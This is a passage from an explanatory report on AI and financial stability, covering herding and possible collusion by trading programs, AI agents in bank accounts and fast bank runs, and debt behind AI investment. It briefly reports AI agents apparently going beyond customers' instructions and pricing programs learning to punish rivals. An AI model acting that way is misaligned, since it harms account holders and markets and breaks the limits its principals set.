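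Manipulation would be easier to fit into existing law. If a program repeatedly pushed up a price and sold to the investors who followed, regulators would at least have a suspicious pattern of trades. They would still have to decide whose intent mattered. The developer may not have foreseen the strategy, and the firm may have seen only that the program was profitable. If people can't interpret the program's decisions, which is part of what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, regulators may not be able to settle the question from its records.

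One answer is to hold firms responsible for what their programs do. Breeden said that a human must be accountable for a model, 信報 reported. A firm that discovered its program was punishing rivals and kept using it would then struggle to claim ignorance. But if firms were liable only for what they knew, they might avoid examining their programs closely.

Regulators could instead test the programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* described a proposal to certify that a program competes, based on its own behaviour rather than on whether it has an agreement with anyone. In the example, such a test could check whether a program buys about the most profitable amount given its rival's order. A program that kept buying 300 shares would fail, whether it did so to avoid punishment or because it had learned badly. But a cautious program might also fail, for instance because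 its owner had set a strict limit on losses.

### What market data could show

To measure herding, regulators would need to know who placed each order and which AI model, if any, helped decide it. They already collect much of the data on who places orders. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail links orders for shares and options to brokers and their customers. The AI model is harder to identify, particularly if a person enters the order after asking a chatbot.

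With that information, regulators could compare the correlation between traders who use the same model with the correlation between similar traders who don't. They could also make a rough estimate of the average correlation from total orders alone. If 100 traders in the earlier example had a combined standard deviation of $33 million, the formula would give an average correlation of about 0.1. Regulators should measure stressful days separately, because the correlation could be low on average but rise sharply in a crash.

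Correlated orders don't prove that AI caused the herding. Traders may sell together because they have separately reached the same correct conclusion. Hansen and Lee noted that economists call this "spurious herding". A sudden change to a model would provide a better test. If a supplier updated its model and all the funds using it then started selling bank shares while similar funds using other models didn't, the update would be the likelier cause, because news about banks would probably have affected both groups.

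Regulators could look for signs of collusion, such as prices that respond slowly to news or gaps between buying and selling prices that are wider than dealers' costs and risks can explain, but both also have innocent explanations. Rivals' reactions when one program becomes more aggressive, for example after its owner changes the software, would provide stronger evidence. If the rivals also trade more aggressively for a short time and then ease off together, they may be punishing it. If they carry on as before, a shared learning error or ordinary caution is more likely.

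Regulators could also create that situation by running firms' programs in a simulated market and forcing one to place larger orders. Calvano and colleagues did this with pricing programs in an experiment described in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rivals retaliated temporarily, and then prices gradually recovered. The simulation would have to resemble the real market closely, since programs that collude in one setting may stop in another.

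## Could AI agents empty a bank in minutes?

In Milan, Barr didn't say which banks had caught unverifiable AI agents in customers' accounts, or how often. In *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risks. Customers had generally supplied the login details themselves, though some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions, according to another October report, EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026).

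A bank can be on that list without having had an incident. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cites a source who said Morgan Stanley had blocked outside agents but hadn't seen any rogue ones. The article also quotes Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab. He gets a daily report of how often Schwab has blocked an agent, and said "it's not many". That is the closest thing to a count so far, but it leaves out any agents Schwab failed to recognise.

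### How an agent gets into an account

The simplest way for a customer to give an agent access to her bank account is to share her password. The agent then logs in from its developer's computers, so the bank sees the right username and password coming from an unfamiliar place. If the bank texts the customer a security code, she can share that too. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported experts' warnings about sharing too much with AI, which would apply to passwords.

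An agent can also work through the customer's own browser. She logs in as usual and lets the agent click and type for her. This is harder to spot because the bank sees her normal computer and a normal login. Some clues remain, such as forms filled in unusually fast, but an agent can slow down.

A data connection gives the bank the most control. The customer approves the connection on the bank's website, and the bank gives the outside service a digital key that works only for certain tasks. The bank knows which service is connecting and can cancel the key without changing the customer's password. Citigroup lets some outside services read account information this way but doesn't let agents log in or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

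None of these routes proves that the customer wants a particular transfer. A login shows only that someone can get into the account. Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay an $84 electricity bill, but the agent misreads the amount and sends $8,400. The bank receives a correctly formed request from a properly logged-in account, just as it would if she had meant to send $8,400.

A security code can help if it is tied to the payment's amount and recipient, as European Union rules require for many online payments. A code for $84 to the electricity company wouldn't work for any other amount or recipient. If the agent entered the wrong amount, the customer would see it before approving the payment. But if she has also given the agent access to her text messages, it can read the code and approve the payment itself.

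### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals a customer's password, the customer generally loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if the theft appears on her bank statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

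The rule treats her differently if she gave someone the password herself. If she lends a friend her card and PIN to withdraw $100 and the friend takes $600, the bank doesn't have to refund her. Her protection begins once she tells the bank the friend no longer has permission.

The rule was written with people in mind, and it isn't clear whether software counts as the friend. A banking industry source told Dunya News that a transfer can't be considered unauthorised if the customer shared her credentials, as the Consumer Bankers Association also argues. On that reading, the customer with the electricity bill would have to recover the extra $8,316 from the recipient or from the agent's developer, whose terms of service may rule out compensation.

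Businesses have less protection because Regulation E covers only personal accounts. Under the state laws that govern most business transfers, a bank can usually make the company bear the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had both agreed to. A company that lets an agent use its approved login would probably have a weak claim against the bank.

Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who should pay for their mistakes, Albu reported. It wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Officials also think the law may need clarifying. Until the law is clear, uncertainty about liability probably slows the spread of agents, because banks will block them and customers will be wary of using them if they expect to pay for the mistakes.

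### A drain and a panic

Much of the recent alarm about agents and deposits concerns interest rates. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can buy things for people through a digital wallet. Shares in JPMorgan and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days because investors feared Muse would help customers find cheaper alternatives, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026).

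*Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, warned that such assistants could soon move household cash automatically into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so moving $10,000 would earn a household $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined profits, Albu reported. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it competes with banks as a lender and sells savings products.

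Those figures describe a steady drain, in which depositors lose less by waiting than they would in a run. A customer who waits a month to move $10,000 loses about $27 in interest. A company with $10 million in a failing bank could lose part of that money by waiting an hour. A bank can stop a drain by paying more interest, but suddenly raising rates during a panic may make it look desperate.

Draining a bank also doesn't take much money out of the banking system. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, argued that agents therefore threaten banks' profits long before they threaten their deposits. If a customer moves $10,000 from JPMorgan to an online bank, the online bank has the deposit. Even if she buys a fund that invests in government debt, the seller of that debt puts the money in a bank.

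But a drain can weaken a bank until it becomes vulnerable to a run. The small bank in the earlier example owes depositors $100 million and has $8 million more in assets than it owes. If it makes $1 million a year and has to start paying an extra 3% on half its deposits, its costs rise by $1.5 million and it loses $500,000 a year. At that rate the $8 million would last 16 years, but large depositors would probably leave much sooner.

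### How a fast run would unfold

Barr warned that a run by AI agents could happen too fast for banks to raise cash in their usual ways or for regulators to step in, Charles reported. Barr didn't give a timetable, but such a run might go as follows.

1. At 10:00 a bank reports a loss, and its share price falls 20%.
2. By 10:01 agents that watch for such news have compared the bank with others. Many of them use similar AI models, so they reach the same conclusion, much as herding traders might.
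3. By 10:03 they have sent transfers to accounts they opened months ago for this purpose.
4. By 10:10 the bank has paid out all its cash. Its treasurer is still finding out which securities she can sell, and her contact at the central bank has only just heard about the problem.
5. By 10:30 customers without agents have heard that payments are failing, and they try to withdraw too.

People do all of this already, but they have to notice the news, believe it and find time to log in. Those delays give a bank time to correct a false rumour or arrange a loan. Agents would remove most of the delays, and might act on a false report as readily as a true one. In June 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, warned regulators that AI could trigger bank runs in seconds, according to a newsletter from IntraFi, a company that helps banks manage deposits. The difference between seconds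 and minutes matters little to a bank that needs several hours to raise money.

### Silicon Valley Bank, with and without agents

The fastest large run on record, at Silicon Valley Bank, shows how little time banks have even without AI agents. The bank, a California lender to technology companies and their investors, had $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Fed's April 2023 review of the failure, which Barr led.

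Silicon Valley Bank's deposits had been shrinking for about a year as technology companies spent their cash. To raise money, the bank sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion, which it announced on 8 March 2023. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank ended the day about $1 billion short of cash, according to California's banking regulator. The bank expected customers to take another $100 billion on 10 March, the Fed's review reported, but regulators closed it that morning. Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, so money left Silicon Valley Bank about 35 times as fast on 9 March.

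If the withdrawals on 9 March were spread evenly over ten hours, the bank lost $4.2 billion an hour, or $70 million a minute. The withdrawals it expected the next day would have been $10 billion an hour. Paying out $42 billion on 9 March left the bank about $1 billion short, so it must have had roughly $41 billion available, including anything it borrowed. That would last nearly ten hours at the 9 March rate and about four at the rate expected the next day.

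The table shows how long the $41 billion would last if agents controlled some of the deposits. It assumes that every agent withdraws all the deposits it controls at a steady pace, that other customers withdraw in proportion to the pace of 9 March, and that the payment system can handle all the withdrawals.

| Share of deposits agents withdraw | Agents take 4 hours | Agents take 1 hour | Agents take 10 minutes |
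|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 hours 13 minutes | 6 hours 13 minutes | 6 hours 13 minutes |
| 25% | 2 hours 55 minutes | 52 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour 43 minutes | 27 minutes | 5 minutes |

In the top row, the agents' speed makes no difference. The bank can immediately pay the $17.5 billion they withdraw, and it runs out of cash only when other customers have withdrawn the rest. Speed matters only if agents withdraw more than the bank has available, which here is about 23% of deposits. Agents would also have to agree that it was time to withdraw. If they controlled half the deposits but only half the agents reacted, the middle row would apply.

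According to the Fed's review, Silicon Valley Bank hadn't tested borrowing from the Fed's discount window, which lends to banks against good collateral, and it couldn't move its securities there in the hours it had. Faster withdrawals might therefore only have made it fail sooner. Agents would make more difference at a better-prepared bank that could raise the money in three or four hours.

### Why most deposits may stay put

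Crosman (2026) reported in *American Banker* that experts thought bank runs by AI agents possible but unlikely, because technical hurdles and depositor inertia would prevent Muse or another agent from moving all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon.

AI agents would face considerable hurdles to emptying a bank in minutes. Before an agent can move someone's savings, it needs an account to send them to. Opening one means passing identity checks, which may require a photo of the customer's face or passport. Linking the two accounts can take another day or two if the new bank verifies the link with small test payments. The agent also needs access to the customer's current bank, and JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America have all restricted outside agents.

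Inertia also keeps deposits in place. Savers could have earned far more on much of that $1.6 trillion by spending half an hour online, but they didn't move it. Many use the account to receive their salary and pay their bills, and some don't want to think about switching. A customer who hasn't opened a savings account in ten years may not set up an agent to do it either.

Even a persistent agent would face defences that banks built for other reasons. Many banks limit how much a personal customer can send online in a day, often to a few thousand dollars. Fraud systems hold unusual payments, such as a customer's first transfer of her entire savings to a new account. Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments, closes in the evening and for most of the weekend, which gives regulators time to act. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and announced that Sunday that they would protect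 all its depositors.

Deposit insurance is the strongest defence. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership. A family with $20,000 in a failing bank will normally get all of it back within days, so an AI agent that takes the insurance into account has no need to move the money for safety.

Some of these barriers are weaker than they look. Inertia comes partly from the effort of comparing accounts and filling in forms, and an agent does that work. The customer has to decide only once, when she sets up the agent. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argued that lenders could no longer profit from customers' inertia. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought that Apollo's chief economist might be premature, but only slightly.

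Surveys offer only indirect evidence on how quickly habits will change. PYMNTS Intelligence's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) reports a survey in which 37% of AI "power users" relied on AI as their main tool for managing money. But heavy users of AI aren't typical customers, and asking a chatbot for a budget is very different from letting it empty an account.

AI agents already make payments where no bank can block them. They have carried out more than 138 million transactions through a payment system run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Charles reported. The software can therefore make payments, and the main obstacle is access to bank accounts.

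Banks control that access and have mixed motives for restricting it. JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon called outside agents "just too risky" for clients and the bank, Dunya News reported. Keeping them out also helps banks hold on to deposits that pay little interest. JPMorgan is developing its own tool, Smart Cash, which would move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-paying brokerage products, according to PYMNTS. Customers would earn more, and JPMorgan would keep their business. Rivals and regulators may push banks to open up, which would weaken the blocks.

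### Large business accounts

The American Banker experts answered a question about all consumers' deposits. A bank can fail long before it loses all its deposits, and consumers aren't the customers most likely to run. Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits on its last full day, and most of that money belonged to businesses.

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), used payments data to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Large institutional depositors drove those runs, and small depositors played little part. A bank's defences against a run by households work much less well against large institutional depositors.

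| Defence | Household with $20,000 | Company with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Covers everything | Covers $250,000, or 2.5% |
| Transfer limits | Often a few thousand dollars a day | Often millions, because the company has to pay staff and suppliers |
| Fraud holds | Likely to stop a first transfer of all savings | Less likely to stop a large payment, especially to a known account |
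| Payment hours | Instant payments work around the clock | Fedwire closes, but instant payments of up to $10 million may be possible |
| Inertia | Strong | Weak, because the finance staff watch the cash |

Limited payment hours used to be a better defence against bank runs. The two US instant payment networks, FedNow and RTP, never close, and both now allow single payments of up to $10 million. Many banks set lower limits for their customers, but a company whose bank allows the maximum could move $10 million at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the bank can't sell securities to raise cash.

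The recent blocks on agents don't help much here either. They target outside software that logs in to personal accounts through a website or app, but large companies often connect their own finance software directly to the bank, with the bank's approval. If a company adds an agent to that software, the agent's payment instructions arrive through the usual channel with the usual credentials.

Unlike households, most large companies have a safeguard that requires two people to approve a big payment, partly to stop employees from stealing. A company would have to drop that rule before an agent could send $10 million alone, and few finance directors would want to defend that decision after a mistake. For now, an agent is more likely to spot the danger, prepare the transfer and ask two people to approve it. If noticing the news and filling in forms used to take a company two hours, the process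 might still shrink to ten minutes, with most of that time spent getting the second approval.

AI also speeds up these customers less than it would households. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were already in close contact with each other and with the same investors, and they needed only phones and laptops to withdraw $42 billion in a day. A run by agents on a bank with mostly insured household deposits therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. The more likely danger is a run on a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, which AI could shorten from a day to an hour or two.

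### Ways to slow a run, and what they cost

Banks could limit how much any customer can withdraw in a day. If Silicon Valley Bank had capped daily withdrawals at 10% of each account, it could have lost at most $17.5 billion on 9 March, and its $41 billion would have lasted into a third day. But a company with $2 million in its account and a $300,000 payroll due that day could have withdrawn only $200,000, leaving some of its staff unpaid. Customers who know about a cap also have a reason to start withdrawing earlier.

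A gentler measure would be to hold large payments to new recipients for 24 hours, which would give the bank a day to raise cash and would also catch some fraud. But a family buying a house might miss the deposit deadline if nobody had warned them about the hold. Careful customers could also get around it by opening a second account elsewhere and sending it a small payment in advance, which an agent could do for them routinely. The bank could apply holds only to agents, but it would first have to recognise them, which is the problem Barr described.

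Banks could instead hold more liquid assets, which would spare customers these restrictions but cost them interest. Suppose the small bank with $100 million in deposits moves $20 million from loans paying 7% to safe securities paying 4%. Its liquid assets would double to $40 million, but it would lose $600,000 a year in interest, equal to 0.6% of its deposits. It would probably recover this by paying less on savings or charging more for loans.

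That helps a great deal if depositors want $35 million, but very little if agents try to withdraw $80 million in ten minutes, because the bank would run out after five minutes instead of two and a half. To survive on liquid assets alone, the bank would need $80 million of them and could hardly lend at all. Silicon Valley Bank would have needed $142 billion in liquid assets, about 81% of its deposits, to meet the withdrawals of 9 March and those it expected the next day.

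Large depositors can reduce the danger by splitting their money. IntraFi runs a network that divides a big deposit into insured pieces at many banks, which gives the customer much less reason to join a run. IntraFi charges banks a fee, so customers may get a lower interest rate. The network also suits a company with $10 million better than one with $1 billion.

Faster central bank lending looks like the best response to a run that takes minutes. Checking the collateral is the slow part, and a bank can do that in advance. If the small bank had already pledged its $88 million of loans, and the central bank lent 75 cents against each dollar, the small bank could borrow $66 million at once. With its original $20 million in liquid assets, it would have $86 million, enough to cover the $80 million run.

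Barr said in May 2024 that the Fed was considering making larger banks hold cash reserves and pledged collateral in proportion to their uninsured deposits. *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026) reported that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, has also suggested counting the ability to borrow from the discount window towards a bank's liquidity. Hill said Silicon Valley Bank had shown that banks can't always sell securities fast enough, but he acknowledged that stigma remained a problem. Banks avoid the window because they fear that borrowing from it will make them look weak, and a treasurer with ten minutes to decide has no time to hesitate.

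To keep up with agents, the Fed would have to lend through the discount window at any hour and almost automatically. Customers would notice very little, since pledging loans as collateral mainly means paperwork for the bank. But the Fed would have no time to check whether the bank was sound. If the bank failed anyway, uninsured depositors with fast agents would already have withdrawn all their money, using cash the bank borrowed from the Fed. Because the Fed would have first claim on the pledged loans, more of the loss would fall on slower uninsured depositors and on the deposit insurance fund, which all banks pay for.

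## Could losses on AI investment spread through the financial system?

Losses on AI investment could be the kind of bad news that starts a bank run. EconoTimes reported that Barr said in Milan that AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets exceeded $3 trillion and had grown faster than their recorded debt. He also said that increasingly complex financing could make it harder for investors to tell who would bear the losses.

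### What the $3 trillion covers

Barr took the figure from the Fed's November Financial Stability Report, which for the first time had a section on borrowing for data centres. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, the figure covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It consists entirely of off-balance-sheet obligations, meaning commitments to pay that a company doesn't record as debt in its accounts.

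More than $1 trillion is rent on leases the companies have signed but that haven't begun. The other $2 trillion or more consists of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for an agreed amount of something, such as electricity, even if it doesn't use it. With a residual value guarantee, it promises to make up the difference if a building or a batch of chips ends up worth less than an agreed sum.

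The Fed published only those broad totals. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Commitment | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees and similar support for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

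The $3 trillion is a ceiling on what the companies might pay, and their losses would almost certainly be much smaller because they would get something useful for most of the commitments. Alphabet's $707 billion includes contracts for content, some of which may have little to do with AI. The Fed also added up payments due over many years at face value. Rent of $100 million a year for 20 years counts as $2 billion, although a company could cover it with about $1.25 billion today if it earned 5% a year on the money. For these reasons, the Fed warned that the figure isn't directly comparable with debt.

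In other ways the figure is too low. It leaves out the developers, AI laboratories and start-ups that do business with the seven companies. It may also leave out Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, signed in August, seven weeks after the date of the Fed's data. Including it would raise guarantees from about 4% to about 7% of Cape Fear Advisors' total. That share is still small, but guarantees deserve particular attention because a company that guarantees another's obligations can take a loss if the other company fails.

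Barr expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion before the end of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), it had already done so by the middle of the year. The Bank of England made a similar estimate of the total, putting the largest cloud computing companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion in debt and other commitments, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported.

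### How companies borrow for AI

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reported that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expected it to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Chipmakers, by contrast, were still funding their own expansion, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper described in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

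The simplest way to borrow is to sell bonds. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026, Lichtenberg reported, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade bond issues by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. A pension fund that buys a bit of every new bond is therefore lending far more to AI than it used to, even if its managers never decided to invest more in AI. European savers are exposed too, because some of the companies borrow in euros.

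Companies can also borrow from investment funds through private credit, loans that don't trade on a public market. The Fed's $680 billion figure leaves out debt that companies place directly with a few investors. The Fed estimated outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, but it couldn't measure the private debt as accurately.

Long leases let a technology company use a data centre without borrowing to build one. A developer builds the site, the technology company agrees to rent it for perhaps 15 or 20 years, and the developer borrows against the promised rent. The lender then relies on the technology company's ability to pay the rent, even though the developer owes the debt.

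The developer often sets up a separate company to own the site and take out the loan. If that company defaults, its lenders can usually claim the data centre and the rent but nothing else the developer owns. This protects the developer but makes the loan riskier, so lenders may ask a financially stronger company for a guarantee. Meta, for example, guaranteed the value of the buildings at its campus in Louisiana. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thought it was unlikely to have to pay.

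Suppliers can also invest in their own customers. Barr said that large cloud companies and chipmakers held more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which used the money to buy or rent chips and computing from the same investors. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker can report $1 billion of sales before anyone outside the arrangement has paid for anything. Barr thought the sums were small for the suppliers but essential to the start-ups, which would eventually need paying customers to replace that funding.

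Lichtenberg reported that the riskier parts of data-centre debt are held mostly by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, other private lenders and business development companies, which are US investment funds that lend to smaller businesses. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, developers, the separate companies that own data-centre sites, private credit funds and electricity companies. Barr warned that a sell-off could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

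### One data centre, from tenant to bank

An invented example shows how a loss could pass along this chain. A data centre costs $1 billion. Its developer sets up a separate company to own it, puts in $200 million and borrows $800 million from a private credit fund at 8% interest. An AI start-up rents the site for $100 million a year, after running costs. Investors will pay ten times the annual rent for such sites, so this one is worth the $1 billion it cost.

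1. The start-up runs out of money and stops paying rent. The only new tenant the owner can find offers $60 million a year.
2. At ten times the new rent, the site is worth $600 million. The rent doesn't cover the $64 million of annual interest, so the owner defaults and the developer loses its $200 million.
3. The fund takes over a site worth $600 million in place of a loan of $800 million, and so loses $200 million.
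4. The fund had made five such loans, for $4 billion in total, using $3 billion from insurers and other investors and $1 billion borrowed from a bank. The investors take losses before the bank does. They lose about 7% of their money, and the bank loses nothing.

The failure of one start-up is manageable, but the five sites may have similar tenants, which could all fail in the same year if demand for AI disappoints. The table compares these cases. The last column shows what happens if a large technology company has guaranteed that each site will be worth at least $700 million.

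| Who loses | One site fails | All five fail | All five fail, with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | $200 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Technology company | Nothing | Nothing | $500 million |
| Fund's investors | $200 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Fund's bank | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The bank would lose money only if the sites were worth less than $200 million each. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the buildings and power supply the rest. Even if the equipment became worthless, each site might still sell for about $333 million.

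But the bank can make matters worse for others by protecting itself. Selling five data centres takes months. The fund has assets worth $3 billion and owes the bank $1 billion. If its agreement with the bank limits its debt to a quarter of its assets, it has to sell about $333 million of assets right away to repay the bank. A hurried sale lowers the price of similar loans, so other funds have to report losses too. If the fund's investors also want their money back, it has to sell more or refuse them. An insurer that can't withdraw its money might then sell government bonds, which have nothing to do with AI.

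A real bank might also have lent to the developer and to the company that supplies the electricity, so it could lose money on several of these loans at once. The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion is useful because it covers private credit funds, developers and electricity companies together, but it doesn't show how much of the lending would go bad.

### What happened to telecom lenders

Barr compared borrowing to fund AI with borrowing to fund the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic they expected to grow extremely fast. Executives often claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling each year. That growth, though very fast, was far too little to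 fill all the new cable.

Michael Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, told senators in July 2002 that the telecom industry owed nearly $1 trillion and had lost about $2 trillion in market value. That month WorldCom went bankrupt with about $41 billion of debt. Its bondholders eventually recovered around 36 cents on the dollar, and its shareholders lost everything. Equipment makers suffered too. Lucent had promised its customers as much as $8.1 billion in financing, and some of them went bankrupt.

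The telecom bust did limited damage to the wider financial system. No large US bank failed, though Citigroup and JPMorgan together paid more than $4.5 billion to settle claims from investors who had bought WorldCom's bonds. The US recession of 2001 lasted eight months. The bust shows that lenders can lose a lot of money on a useful technology without a banking crisis following.

The Fed compared the total capital spending and debt issuance of large cloud companies since 2020 with those of telecom companies from 1995, and Barr said the cloud companies had not yet passed the telecom companies' totals. 樊 (2026) wrote in *美联储重磅报告* that the pace of investment could soon exceed that of the telecom cycle. Van Nieuwerburgh projected that AI investment would average about 3.6% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the telecom, railway or electrification booms.

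The biggest AI companies are much stronger borrowers than most telecom companies were. Many telecom companies were new and needed income from the cable to repay their lenders, whereas Microsoft or Alphabet could pay rent on an empty data centre out of its other profits. The same isn't true of start-ups and developers, and the large companies now have less cash to spare than they did in 2024. A strong company's guarantee can also lead lenders to examine a project less carefully.

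Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than cable. Fibre laid in 1999 could still carry traffic 20 years later, and companies that bought it cheaply after the bankruptcies made good use of it. If demand for AI arrives five years late, most of today's chips will be of little use. Lenders to AI projects therefore need their money back sooner. The buildings and power connections should keep more of their value.

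In principle, demand is also easier to measure now, because a cloud company knows how much of its computing capacity customers are using. Telecom companies laid most of their cable before they had traffic for it. Some also made demand look stronger by swapping capacity with each other and reporting the proceeds as revenue. Suppliers' investments in their own customers create similar uncertainty about demand today. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published two days after Barr's speech, warned that this circular financing made underlying demand hard to gauge.

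If a fifth of the $1.1 trillion in public AI debt defaulted and lenders recovered 36 cents on the dollar, as WorldCom's bondholders did, they would lose about $140 billion. A default rate that high would be surprising, because investment-grade companies issued most of the debt. A loss of that size would be painful but bearable if it were spread among thousands of insurers, pension funds and savers. It would be much more dangerous if it fell on investors who had borrowed heavily.

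Barr also said that disappointing returns could hurt the economy even without defaults, because companies may stop building, and households and businesses may spend less. If AI investment were 3.6% of GDP and fell by a third, the drop in spending would equal 1.2% of GDP. The direct loss to US output would be smaller, because the country imports many of the chips.

### Share prices and forced sales

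The financial system could also lose money on AI if share prices fell, and in November 2026 both central banks thought those prices were high. The Fed found that the S&P 500 index of large US companies was expensive relative to profits by historical standards. The index had become cheaper relative to expected profits over the past year, but only because investors had raised their expectations. The extra return investors could expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range.

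The Fed also found that corporate bond spreads, the additional interest companies pay compared with the government, were below their long-run median, although spreads on riskier bonds had risen slightly. Lenders may be right to see little danger, but low spreads leave them with little compensation if they are wrong.

The ECB thought current share prices depended on very ambitious expectations for AI companies' earnings. Competition from cheaper AI models or concerns about financing could undermine those expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Cheaper models would help businesses that use AI but hurt investors who had counted on high prices for it. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that the ECB was also worried about how much of the market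 a few US technology companies made up.

Borrowing can cause a fall in share prices to affect other markets. ECB Vice President Boris Vujčić said that AI funding was spreading from shares to debt, EconoTimes reported. If investors became less hopeful about AI, funds that held AI shares and bonds would lose money, and their investors might withdraw cash. The funds would then have to sell assets, pushing prices down further. He thought the pressure would be worse for funds that had borrowed or had concentrated their holdings in a few companies.

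This is much like what happened to the private credit fund in the example, but it can happen faster because many ordinary investment funds let people withdraw every day and their managers can sell shares within seconds. Managers often start with whatever is easiest to sell, which may be a government bond or a share in a financially sound food company. The fund is then left with a larger proportion of the assets that caused the trouble.

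Barr was less worried about direct losses on AI, partly because the largest banks were well capitalised, than about heavily indebted hedge funds, which he thought might have to sell quickly if prices fell sharply. The Fed found that a small number of hedge funds accounted for most of the sector's record borrowing and used it to trade government bonds and interest-rate contracts as well as shares. A fund that lost money on AI shares might therefore have to sell government bonds, even if those bonds had performed well.

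The Fed and the ECB broadly agreed that banks were not the weakest point. The Fed reported that US banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, was close to record levels. The ECB didn't think euro area banks had material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but said they could still suffer through their close links with investment funds and other non-bank firms. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) noted that protections against system-wide risks are less developed for those firms.

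According to an ECB analysis reported in Newsquawk's *ECB Financial Stability Review*, financial firms in the euro area seem to have limited direct exposure to private credit, so private credit is unlikely to cause a systemic crisis by itself. But insurers and pension funds could lose more if trouble in private credit also lowered the prices of shares and riskier loans. This supports Barr's view that the second round of losses may be worse than the first.

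Even so, Vujčić said on the day of Barr's speech that Europe needed more funding from outside the banks, but that new rules would have to accompany it, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). Investors who buy shares in a start-up can absorb its failure more easily than a bank that must repay depositors on demand. The danger comes when funds promise quick withdrawals or borrow to buy assets that they can't sell quickly.

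### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

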